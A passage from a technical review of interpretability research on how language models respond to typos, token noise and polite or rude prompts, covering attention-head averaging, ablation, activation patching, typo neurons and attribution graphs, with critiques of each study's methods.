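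$$\bar{c}_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} z_i^{(h)} = \frac{1}{H}\,\Delta_i^{\text{attention}}$$

These vectors do share coordinates, but their average is the layer's attention output divided by the number of heads, apart from a constant vector that some models add. The average keeps the total effect of attention in that layer but loses each head's contribution.

Averaging attention maps across heads can hide changes in individual heads. In an example with two heads and two tokens, head A gives the tokens weights of (0.9, 0.1) on the clean prompt, and head B gives them (0.1, 0.9). On the perturbed prompt the heads swap, so A has (0.1, 0.9) and B has (0.9, 0.1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both prompts, so the averaged map shows no change even though each head has moved 80% of its attention to the other token.

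The residual stream may still change a lot. Suppose that head A contributes (10, 0) when it puts all its weight on the first token, head B contributes (0, 10), and the second token contributes nothing through either head. Attention then adds (9, 1) to the stream for the clean prompt and (1, 9) for the perturbed one, a displacement of about 11.3. Averaging the heads after the projection halves these vectors but keeps the change, while averaging before the projection can lose it. For example, if each head outputs a single number, the clean outputs are 9 and 1 and the perturbed outputs are 1 and 9, so both pairs average 5.

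Entropy, a common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, doesn't change with the swap either. It is 0 bits when all the weight is on one token and 1 bit when two tokens share it equally. Each head in the example has an entropy of 0.47 bits before and after the swap, while the averaged map has 1 bit. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports this mismatch between per-head and averaged entropy in an image model. The model had lower entropy per head than the original DINOv2 model, but high entropy after averaging the heads' attention, because each head concentrated on a different part of the image.

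A safer method is to compare each head with itself and only then average the size of the change:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} \left|\alpha_{ij}'^{(h)} - \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\right|$$

where $\alpha'$ is the weight on the perturbed prompt. This gives 0.8 in the example. It does require the two prompts to have matching tokens.

Averaging attention weights across heads is still reasonable when the heads mostly agree. In *ProxyAttn* (2025), a method for processing long prompts faster, heads tended to focus on the same tokens and differed mainly in how concentrated their attention was, so ranking tokens by average attention was a good approximation for individual heads. An average can also serve as a first overview. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, averages over heads to see how attention disperses, then examines each head to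 find those that process the image. *GMAR* (2025) argues against treating heads equally in explanations of image models, because this mixes significant features with less relevant ones. The same objection applies to a typo that affects one word and perhaps only a few heads.

### Ablation and activation patching

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether its output matters. Researchers can test that with ablation, which switches off a component to see how the model's output changes. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and not necessarily neutral. If a head always adds roughly the same large vector, later layers may depend on that vector, and removing it can worsen the model's output for reasons unrelated to the task.

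Mean ablation replaces the output of a head or neuron with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the output from a different prompt. The choice of method doesn't always matter much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for maths problems lowered performance on an arithmetic test by about 60% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and 55% when they were replaced with averages.

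Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on the other version of the same prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, distinguishes between patching corrupted values into the clean run and patching clean values into the corrupted run. The first tests whether the model needs that component intact to give its usual output. The second tests whether repairing that component alone is enough to restore the output. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for instance if a second head can do the same job.

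Code meant to ablate one attention head can instead remove parts of all of them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code for GPT-2, which zeroed a slice of the attention output after the projection had mixed the heads together. The correct method zeroes the head's values before the projection. Huang compared the two methods on a task that involved completing a repeated sequence of four words. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

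Huang also shows why accuracy can be a poor measure. GPT-2 completed 99.5% of the sequences correctly, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct word was more sensitive. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. But the same five heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task, and their extra effect on the copying task wasn't reliably larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat), so it isn't clear that they matter for copying in particular.

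Activation patching also needs checks. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, patched whole layers in models that had failed on maths problems with typos and other surface noise. They first replaced the hidden states in every layer with clean ones, which should restore nearly all the correct answers. This restored 100% in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but at most 67% in three other models, so the researchers treated the results for those three as exploratory. They also patched in random values as a lower bound. In Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the random values recovered 20.5% of the failures, so it is hard to attribute all of a recovery to the clean information.

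In the two models that passed the first check, patching early layers recovered the most answers. Patching tended to recover fewer answers at layers where clean and noisy hidden states differed more (correlations of −0.72 to −0.88). But neighbouring layers give similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. An early patch also has a built-in advantage, because it gives nearly all the later layers cleaner input.

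### Six kinds of damage to a text

Chan and colleagues combined these methods with measures of hidden states and output. They took 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and damaged them in six ways. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

The study measured the effect on output with output divergence and negative log-likelihood (NLL). Output divergence is the number of single edits needed to turn one generated text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. NLL is the average surprisal per token, so a higher value means the text is less predictable to the model. The smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 3.92 on clean text.

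| Perturbation | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Typos (neighbouring keys) | 0.514 | 0.796 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.387 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

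At a 5% rate, typos changed the generated text almost three times as much as random tokens did. But the typo rate is per character and the random-token rate is per token, so this doesn't show that a misspelled word is worse than a wrong one. If a token has four characters on average, a 5% typo rate damages nearly one token in five, and a 30% rate damages about three in four. A fairer comparison would match the number of damaged words.

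NLL can also be misleading for typos. It fell from 7.19 to 6.96 when the typo rate rose from 30% to 50%. Heavy misspelling breaks words into many short tokens, each of which may be easier to predict than a whole word.

Typos and random characters made GPT-2's hidden states least similar, by CKA, to those for clean text, while shuffling left them fairly similar. Mismatched token positions probably exaggerate the change for typos. At higher rates, typos lowered the intrinsic dimension of the early layers, and random tokens raised it the most. This may be because misspelled words break into the same few short fragments, while random tokens come from the whole vocabulary.

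Neither family of models was more robust overall. Compared with clean text, 30% typos raised NLL by about 0.5 less in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5, but shuffling raised it by 0.3 more. Typos changed GPT-2's generated text slightly more than Qwen's. The families use different tokenizers, so their per-token averages aren't strictly comparable.

Chan and colleagues also used a method called HotFlip to search for the most harmful replacements. At each randomly chosen position, they used the gradient of the NLL with respect to the token's starting vector to shortlist 50 replacements. They tried all 50 and kept the one that raised the NLL most, if any did.

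At a 30% rate, the chosen tokens gave GPT-2 an NLL of 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens in the same positions. The attack did more harm than this control in all six models at both reported rates. A higher NLL is unsurprising because the attack selects for it. Output divergence, which it didn't directly select for, rose only from 0.57 to 0.64. Much of the attack's strength seems to come from trying many candidates, since the NLL was only 8.91 with a shortlist of one. Most of these replacements would make no sense to a human reader, so the attack gives little idea of how ordinary typing errors affect a model.

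### Which heads respond in GPT-2

Chan and colleagues gave four scores to each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. The previous-token score is the average weight that a head gives to the token just before the current one. For the duplicate score, they repeated a random sequence of tokens and measured how much weight the head gave, at each token in the second copy, to that token's first occurrence. The induction score uses the same text but measures the weight on the token after that first occurrence. For example, if "Tbilisi is old" appears early in a text and "Tbilisi is" appears later, an induction head at the second "is" attends to "old", which helps the model repeat the phrase.

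When a head with a high copying score attends to a token, what it adds to the stream makes that token more likely in the output. To calculate the score, Chan and colleagues passed the starting vectors of 5,000 random tokens through the head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding matrix. The score is the share of those tokens that came out among the model's top five predictions.

The researchers then correlated each score with the change in attention entropy at a 30% perturbation rate. They divided each position's entropy by its maximum possible value, so that later positions don't have higher values just because they have more tokens to attend to.

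| Head score | Typos | Random tokens | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.22 | −0.47 | −0.67 |
| Duplicate | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Induction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Copying | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more than other heads. This makes sense, since damage breaks up the repeated phrases they usually follow. Heads that usually attend to the previous token showed the opposite tendency. All four correlations were weaker for typos than for the other two perturbations in the table. The correlations also describe only how widely the heads spread their attention. A head could attend to entirely the wrong word without any change in entropy, as in the example of the two heads that swap tokens.

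In their patching experiments, Chan and colleagues restored the clean output of one head at a time and measured the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O(\text{patched}) - O(\text{perturbed})}{O(\text{clean}) - O(\text{perturbed})} \times 100$$

where $O$ is one of the two output measures. If the NLL is 3.9 on clean text, 8.6 on perturbed text and 8.1 after patching a head, the recovery is 0.5/4.7, or about 11%.

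The copying score predicted recovery best. For NLL, its correlation with recovery was 0.74 with random tokens and 0.60 with shuffling, and for output divergence it was 0.66 and 0.34. The correlations for the other three scores were between −0.17 and 0.25. Heads with large matrices might have a strong effect regardless of what they do, so Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for each head's layer and matrix size. The copying score's correlations for NLL were then 0.73 and 0.51.

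They don't claim that copying itself makes these heads influential, because heads with high copying scores may be influential for some other reason. Their confidence intervals also don't cover variation between passages, models or random perturbations. A copying head's clean output carries the identities of the original words, so patching it into the perturbed run gives the model information that the damaged text no longer contains. Patching therefore shows that the head is useful when the text is intact, but not that it helps repair damaged text.

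The patching experiments also left out typos, because the method needs the two versions to have matching token positions. Chan and colleagues' results therefore show how heads' attention changes with typos, but not which heads affect the answer.

In the blog post *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, emilyzfliu ablated the GPT-2 heads whose entropy changed most, one at a time. With random character noise, removing either of two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the clean output, which suggests that these heads passed on the damage. With shuffled text, most removals made the output worse, and with random tokens they made little difference. So a large change in entropy doesn't show whether a head helps, harms or barely affects the output. The post tested only a few heads, had no randomly chosen heads for comparison, and counted any change above 0.15% as an effect,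 so some of these results could be due to chance.

### Guessing words from misspelled definitions

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons and attention heads that respond specifically to typos. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). From 62,643 definitions in the WordNet dictionary, they kept the 5,000 for which each model was most confident of the correct word, or 1,000 for the Llama models, so that accuracy without typos was 100%.

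Each typo was a random letter or digit inserted into one of the tokens that mattered most for the answer. For example, "a young swan" became "a youneg s5wan" after two typos. A single typo lowered accuracy to 0.69 in the smallest Llama model and to between 0.86 and 0.96 in the others. Larger models were also more robust to many typos.

Tsuji and colleagues included the control needed in the "Geotgia" example. The typo "youneg" is two tokens, "you" and "neg", while "young" is one, so they also gave the models the correct spelling split into two tokens, such as "y" and "oung". A component that responds to "youneg" but not to "y" and "oung" is probably responding to more than the extra token.

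They looked for such components among the neurons of the feed-forward parts. A feed-forward part expands the vector at each position into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each, and then condenses the list again. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. (The "ambiguity neurons" that Zhang and colleagues found are coordinates of the hidden state, which is a different thing.) If $s_n$ is the average activation of neuron $n$ at the altered words and the answer, its typo score is

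$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}}, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

A neuron with averages of 0.1 on clean text, 0.2 on split text and 0.8 on misspelled text scores 0.6. A neuron with averages of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 on the same texts scores only 0.1, because split text activates it almost as much as misspelled text. Tsuji and colleagues call the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons". Most neurons scored close to zero and a few scored much higher, so the label doesn't just reflect an arbitrary cut-off.

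The subtraction may remove some neurons that help with typos. Models have to reassemble any word that is split into fragments, whether or not it is spelled correctly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied this reassembly by feeding models text in single characters. They compared the hidden states with the model's embedding table and found that many of the original whole-word tokens reappeared. When they removed the directions of those tokens from the hidden states, starting in early layers, accuracy fell sharply. A neuron that helps to reassemble words would be active both for the typo "youneg" and for "young" split into "y" and "oung", so it would get a low typo score even if the model couldn't read the typo without it.

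Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 all had many typo neurons in their middle layers, but they differed in the early and late layers. Gemma 2 had many in the first fifth of its layers, especially in the 9B and 27B models, and few in the last fifth. Its late layers had more when each definition contained 16 typos. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the last fifth.

Tsuji and colleagues interpret these locations using earlier work that describes early layers as combining tokens into words, middle layers as bringing in the wider context, and late layers as refining the prediction. They conclude that models can fix typos from nearby text in either the early or the late layers, and that the middle layers use the wider context. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the positions of the neurons. They didn't ablate the early, middle and late typo neurons separately or test the models without the surrounding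 context.

They also compared 100 misspelled definitions that each Gemma model got right with 100 that it got wrong. In all three models, correct answers were associated with more typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. In the two larger models, wrong answers were associated with more typo neurons in the early layers. Some early-layer neurons may therefore respond to typos without helping to correct them.

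### What the loss on clean text implies

Tsuji and colleagues tested whether typo neurons matter by setting them to zero. They identified the neurons from 100 definitions and tested the Gemma models' accuracy on the other 4,900. If these neurons specialise in fixing typos, removing them should lower accuracy on misspelled definitions but leave it at 1.00 on clean ones.

Accuracy fell on both. The table's last two columns show how much less accurate each model was on misspelled definitions than on clean ones, before and after the ablation.

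| Model | Typos, intact model | Clean, neurons off | Typos, neurons off | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
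| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Ablating the neurons lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on misspelled definitions by 13 points, from 0.86 to 0.73, and on clean ones by 16 points. In proportion to the starting accuracy, the losses were almost equal (15% and 16%). The gap between accuracy on clean and misspelled definitions widened in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family. The neurons may do something extra for typos in those three, but the ablation provides no evidence that they do in the other seven.

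The name "typo neuron" therefore describes when a neuron is unusually active, not what it does. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process general grammar and word structure, which would explain why clean text needs them. They might also respond to anything rare or surprising, including misspelled words. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate neurons that fix typos from those that typos disrupt. They also ran each experiment only once.

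Removing the same number of random neurons did much less harm, usually lowering results by no more than three points (the smallest Llama lost eight or nine). But the comparison isn't equal, because the score selects neurons with large changes in activation, and these probably have larger activations in general than typical neurons. Setting them to zero would then disrupt the processing of any text more. A better control would use random neurons from the same layers with similar average activations.

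Mean ablation would also help here. It sets each typo neuron to its average on clean text, which keeps most of the neuron's normal contribution and removes only its extra response to the typo. If accuracy then fell only on misspelled text, that would be much better evidence that the extra response helps. A rise would suggest that the response was part of the damage.

### Heads that spread their attention

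Tsuji and colleagues scored attention heads in a similar way. For each position $m$, they measured how far a head's attention was from being spread evenly over the $m$ available tokens:

$$\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P_m \,\|\, U_m)}{\log_2 m} = 1 - \frac{\text{entropy of } P_m}{\log_2 m}$$

where $P_m$ is the head's attention and $U_m$ is an even spread. This is Chan and colleagues' normalized entropy turned upside down, so it has the same blind spot for a head that switches from one token to another. Tsuji and colleagues combined these values into an average for each head and again subtracted the larger of the clean and split averages from the misspelled one. They call the 1.5% of heads with the largest scores, positive or negative, "typo heads".

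The largest negative scores were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads fix typos by considering the context widely rather than focusing on particular tokens. However, subtracting the larger of two values tends to make scores negative. If a head's average is 0.5 on clean text, 0.5 on misspelled text and 0.6 on split text, it scores −0.1 even though its attention is no wider with the typo than without it. Where attention does become wider, the reason may simply be that the typo removed the word the head normally attends to.

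The individual heads that Tsuji and colleagues examined in Gemma 2 9B differ in what they do. One seems to link words with similar meanings, and another seems to use nearby text. A third detects sentence boundaries, and the researchers think that typos disrupt it. Most of the typo heads also put a lot of weight on the start-of-text token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists such excessive attention to the first token as one reason to be cautious about treating attention patterns as explanations. A head that moves a little weight from that token to the rest of the text would count as attending more widely, whether or not it uses the context to work out the misspelled word.

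The effect of ablating the heads varied by model. In Gemma 2 27B, removing 22 typo heads lowered accuracy on clean definitions to 0.69, but removing 22 random heads lowered it further, to 0.35. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing typo heads did far more damage, with accuracy at 0.46 compared with 0.97 after removing random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell to 0.10 without the typo heads and 0.09 without the random ones. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that typo heads matter more in smaller models, but they made only one random selection of heads per model, and a single unrepresentative selection could reverse the comparison.

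The collapse in Llama 3.1 8B is surprising. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing five random heads from the same model lowered performance by about 6% on maths problems and 0.2% on a broad knowledge test. Tsuji and colleagues removed more heads, about 15, and their task of producing one exact word may be easier to disrupt. But their random selection may also have included a few essential heads, or their way of setting attention scores to zero may have done more than remove the chosen heads. Repeating the experiment with many random selections would help settle this.

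*Word Form Matters* reaches a different conclusion about context. The study scrambled the inner letters of long words, as in "relatinioshp", and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. The scrambled word's hidden state came about as close to that of the original word with little context as with the full sentence. Comparing hidden states tests the role of context more directly than measuring the spread of attention. But all the words had at least ten letters and kept their first and last letters, so they could often be recognised without context. A typo in a short word, such as "car" for "cat", can't be corrected without it.

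The same study summed the attention that a word's last token gave to all the word's tokens, across all the heads in a layer. The total rose as the letters became more scrambled. In Llama-3.2-1B, two heads in the first layer attended strongly to the word only when it was scrambled, while three in the last layer always did. This suggests that the heads have different roles, but the study didn't test that by ablating them. Part of the rise in total attention may also come from having more tokens to sum, because each unscrambled word was a single token and the scrambled ones were several. Splitting the correctly spelled words into several tokens, as Tsuji and colleagues did, would have controlled for this.

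Yang and colleagues provide the missing intervention, although for split words rather than misspelled ones. When they blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer of the original words. Blocking it from an early layer onwards also lowered accuracy considerably. Early attention within a word therefore seems to matter for reading fragmented text. The effect of splitting words varied widely between models. On an easy science exam, single-character text lowered Gemma-2-9B's score by 3.5 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 35.8.

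Garg and Beck found no single group of heads that their small number-sequence models depended on to recover from damaged inputs. They made heads attend equally to every available position, rather than zeroing them. When they did this to four, six or all eight heads in one layer, accuracy averaged over the layers they tried stayed close to normal. But that average could hide one important layer. In a ten-layer model, if altering one layer lowered accuracy by 30 points and altering the other nine made no difference, the average would fall by only 3 points.

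## Changes of tone

A change of tone usually adds words around a question and leaves the question itself intact, whereas a typo damages a word. The rude version of the Georgia question, for example, ends with "you useless machine". Much of the research on tone measures only whether answers get worse, often in commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't record. This section covers those output tests first, to check whether tone affects answers before looking for an internal cause.

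### Polite and rude prompts

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) re-examined their surprising 2025 finding that ChatGPT-4o answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after very rude prompts (84.8%) than after very polite ones (80.8%). The test had 50 questions, so the gap was only two questions. When they repeated the test in February 2026 and averaged ten runs, the gap was 0.4 percentage points.

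In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They asked each question plainly, with a rude prefix ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?") and with a polite one ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?"). Each model answered every version ten times. Of the 36 comparisons that involved the rude prefix, 27 favoured the plain or polite version and 5 favoured the rude one. Most differences were below two points. Only 4 of all 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

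Cai and colleagues conclude that tone effects mostly fade when they pool the subjects, but Llama is an exception. Over 1,015 humanities questions, it scored 1.9 points higher on plain questions than on rude ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.1. This small difference is their best evidence for a tone effect.

Dobariya and Kumar also tried seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening, on 570 MMLU questions. A few months later, they ran the same questions through the same four models with new prefixes (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*). The table gives each model's lowest and highest average accuracy over ten runs.

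| Model | Prefixes of unequal length | Prefixes of similar length, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) to 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) to 89.0% (rude) |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) to 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) to 87.0% (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) to 90.7% (threatening) | 87.7% (rude) to 90.1% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (sycophantic) to 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) to 88.3% (neutral) |

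Between the two tests, the neutral tone went from best to worst for ChatGPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two large effects, of 11 and 12 points, shrank to 1 and 3. In the earlier test, neutral prompts had no prefix, while the sycophantic prefix was several sentences long. In the later test, every prefix had 18 to 25 words, and the models had to reason step by step before answering. The reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference in results, since it would also explain why Flash Lite's accuracy rose so much in every tone.

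In the later test, ChatGPT-4o's average scores for its best and worst tones differed by 1.2 points, but its score in the neutral tone alone ranged from 86.8% to 89.1% across runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the effect of this variation, and the statistical tests did detect an effect of tone. However, because the runs all used the same questions, they can only show that the effect is stable for those questions.

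The reported effect sizes need the same caution. In the earlier test, threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 1.3 points, with an effect size of 1.6, which is very large by the usual standards. It is that large because the average difference is divided by the standard deviation of the differences across runs, which was only about 0.8 points. The 1.3 points amount to seven or eight of the 570 questions, and a different set of questions might well have given another result.

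Tone had a clearer effect on answer length. Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens in the neutral tone and 2,195 in the polite one. But the polite prefix asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully", and the rude one told it not to "give any extra text", so some of the variation may come from those instructions rather than from tone. In contrast, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that polite prompts led to shorter outputs.

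Studies of other languages and of longer rewrites don't settle the direction of the effect either. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) rated the quality of replies from five models and found that polite or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) rewrote 900 maths and science problems in six emotional styles and tested 18 models. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points. Plain paraphrases caused no such drop, and rewriting the emotional versions in a neutral tone recovered most of the loss.

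Those two controls make *TEMPER* better evidence than the tests with prefixes. Rewriting errors can't explain much of the drop, since Dokme and colleagues estimate that the rewriting altered the mathematics in only 0.8% to 1.4% of cases. But an emotional rewrite, unlike a plain paraphrase, may add irrelevant material, such as complaints about a teacher. A neutral rewrite with equally irrelevant additions would show whether the emotion itself matters.

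### How an attribution graph works

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used attribution graphs, a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025 to trace how a model arrived at a particular token. Building a graph takes four steps:

1. Replace the feed-forward parts of the model with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates a feed-forward part but has many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units features. Many have a recognisable theme, such as the word "please".
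2. Run the prompt and record the active features at each position. In a simple transcoder, feature $f$ has the activation $a_f = \max(0,\, w_f \cdot h + b_f)$, where $h$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward part. The feature then adds $a_f d_f$ to the residual stream, where $d_f$ is a fixed direction.
3. Estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. The method holds the attention weights and the normalization factors at their values for this prompt, which makes everything between two features linear. The direct contribution of $f$ to a later feature $g$ at the same position is then $a_f\,(d_f \cdot w_g)$, up to the normalization factor. Features at earlier positions contribute through the attention heads.
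4. Work backwards from the score of the predicted token, adding up each feature's direct contribution and its contributions through other features. The total is the feature's influence.

Suppose a feature for "Georgia" supplies 3 of the 6 units of input to a feature for countries in the Caucasus, and this second feature adds 4 to the score for "Tbilisi". The "Georgia" feature's contribution is half of that 4, or 2, plus whatever it adds to the score directly.

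Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. This is a serious gap for research on tone, since an insult might worsen the answer by drawing attention away from the question. The graph also leaves out weak features (Shimgekar and colleagues kept at most 1,024 per graph), and transcoders only approximate the original layers.

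Shimgekar and colleagues checked the imitation by comparing each model's accuracy with and without transcoders. The difference averaged 1.8 points and never exceeded 4.7, but the effects they wanted to explain were often no larger than that. Random words left the accuracy of the original Qwen3-1.7B almost unchanged (28.0% without them and 28.3% with them), while the version with transcoders fell from 29.3% to 23.7%. A graph of that version could therefore show a disturbance that the original model didn't have.

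### One added word

Shimgekar and colleagues took 300 questions from each of three collections, ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU. They added a single word to the end of each question, chosen from one of five lists of 100 words: polite ("please"), random ("banana"), mildly toxic ("silly"), moderately toxic ("idiot") and highly toxic (strong profanity). The toxicity scores came from the Perspective API, a classifier for abusive text. The models had to answer with a single token.

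| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Mildly toxic | Moderately toxic | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 59.9% | 45.9% | 59.6% | 56.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4% | 19.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0% | 24.8% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
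| Llama-3-8B | 28.7% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 27.8% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 32.3% | 30.4% | 29.8% | 32.4% | 30.8% |

Highly toxic words significantly lowered accuracy in every model except Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy was already low. In four models, accuracy fell steadily as the words became more toxic. Refusals were too rare to explain these drops.

Most of Gemini's 12-point drop came from GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 50.2%. Giving the result of a multi-step calculation in one token is an unusual and probably fragile task. When the models could answer at any length, Gemini's overall drop shrank to 1.9 points, and only 4 of 35 comparisons with the unaltered questions were significant. The effect also depended on the word's position. For GPT-5-nano, highly toxic words lowered accuracy by 4.2% (relative to its original level) at the end of the question but by only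 0.15% at the beginning. Typos also have more effect near the end of a message, but Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse pattern for toxic words, with drops of 9% at the end and 20% at the beginning.

The researchers then made attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each question, they rescaled the activations within each graph and calculated how much each feature's activation varied across the altered versions. They called the quarter of features that varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". These are the averages on ARC-Easy:

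| Added word | Core activation | Core influence | Variant activation | Variant influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 3.404 | 0.051 | 0.856 |
| Polite | 0.168 | 2.483 | 0.106 | 0.999 |
| Random | 0.190 | 2.519 | 0.130 | 1.324 |
| Mildly toxic | 0.191 | 2.689 | 0.109 | 1.037 |
| Moderately toxic | 0.162 | 2.062 | 0.125 | 1.088 |
| Highly toxic | 0.172 | 2.580 | 0.134 | 1.458 |

Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words, especially toxic ones, redirect computation from stable reasoning to features that are sensitive to wording. But their method of sorting features produces part of this pattern by itself. A feature that responds to "banana" is inactive in the original question and active when the word is added, so it varies a lot and counts as variant. Adding a word is therefore almost certain to raise the average activation of variant features. The researchers' list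 of the most active features includes ones for "please", "banana" and various insults, which mostly match the word they added.

Features also count as "core" simply because they vary little, so one that responds to question marks would qualify whether or not it helps with the answer. Core activation fell by 40% after polite words and by 39% after highly toxic ones, so the drop has little to do with toxicity. If the averages in the table use the rescaled activations, a single strongly active new feature could also lower all the others automatically.

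The percentages exaggerate the changes. Variant activation rose by 163% with highly toxic words, but the effect size was only about 0.1 standard deviations. The trend with toxicity was also much weaker outside ARC-Easy. On MMLU, variant features had the most influence after polite words (1.289, compared with 1.094 after highly toxic ones).

### What the random words rule out

Random words such as "banana" aren't hostile, but they reduced accuracy more than highly toxic words did in six of the seven models, and they raised variant activation by about as much on all three collections. Comparing toxic questions only with unaltered ones therefore can't show an effect of tone.

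Insults might still have an effect of their own, even if random words lower accuracy by a similar amount, because the two drops could have different causes. For example, "quantum" after a science question could look like part of the question or a hint at the answer, and an insult is unlikely to cause that confusion. The random condition can't distinguish these causes.

The trend from mildly to highly toxic words is better evidence for an effect of tone, because all of those words are negative. But the lists may differ in how common the words are, how many tokens they take and how naturally they follow a question. The trend is also slight. In a regression across all seven models that controlled for question length and answer rarity, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point per unit of toxicity. A cleaner test would use many pairs like "you useless machine" and "you wonderful machine",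 matched for word frequency and token count.

### Emotion in the hidden states

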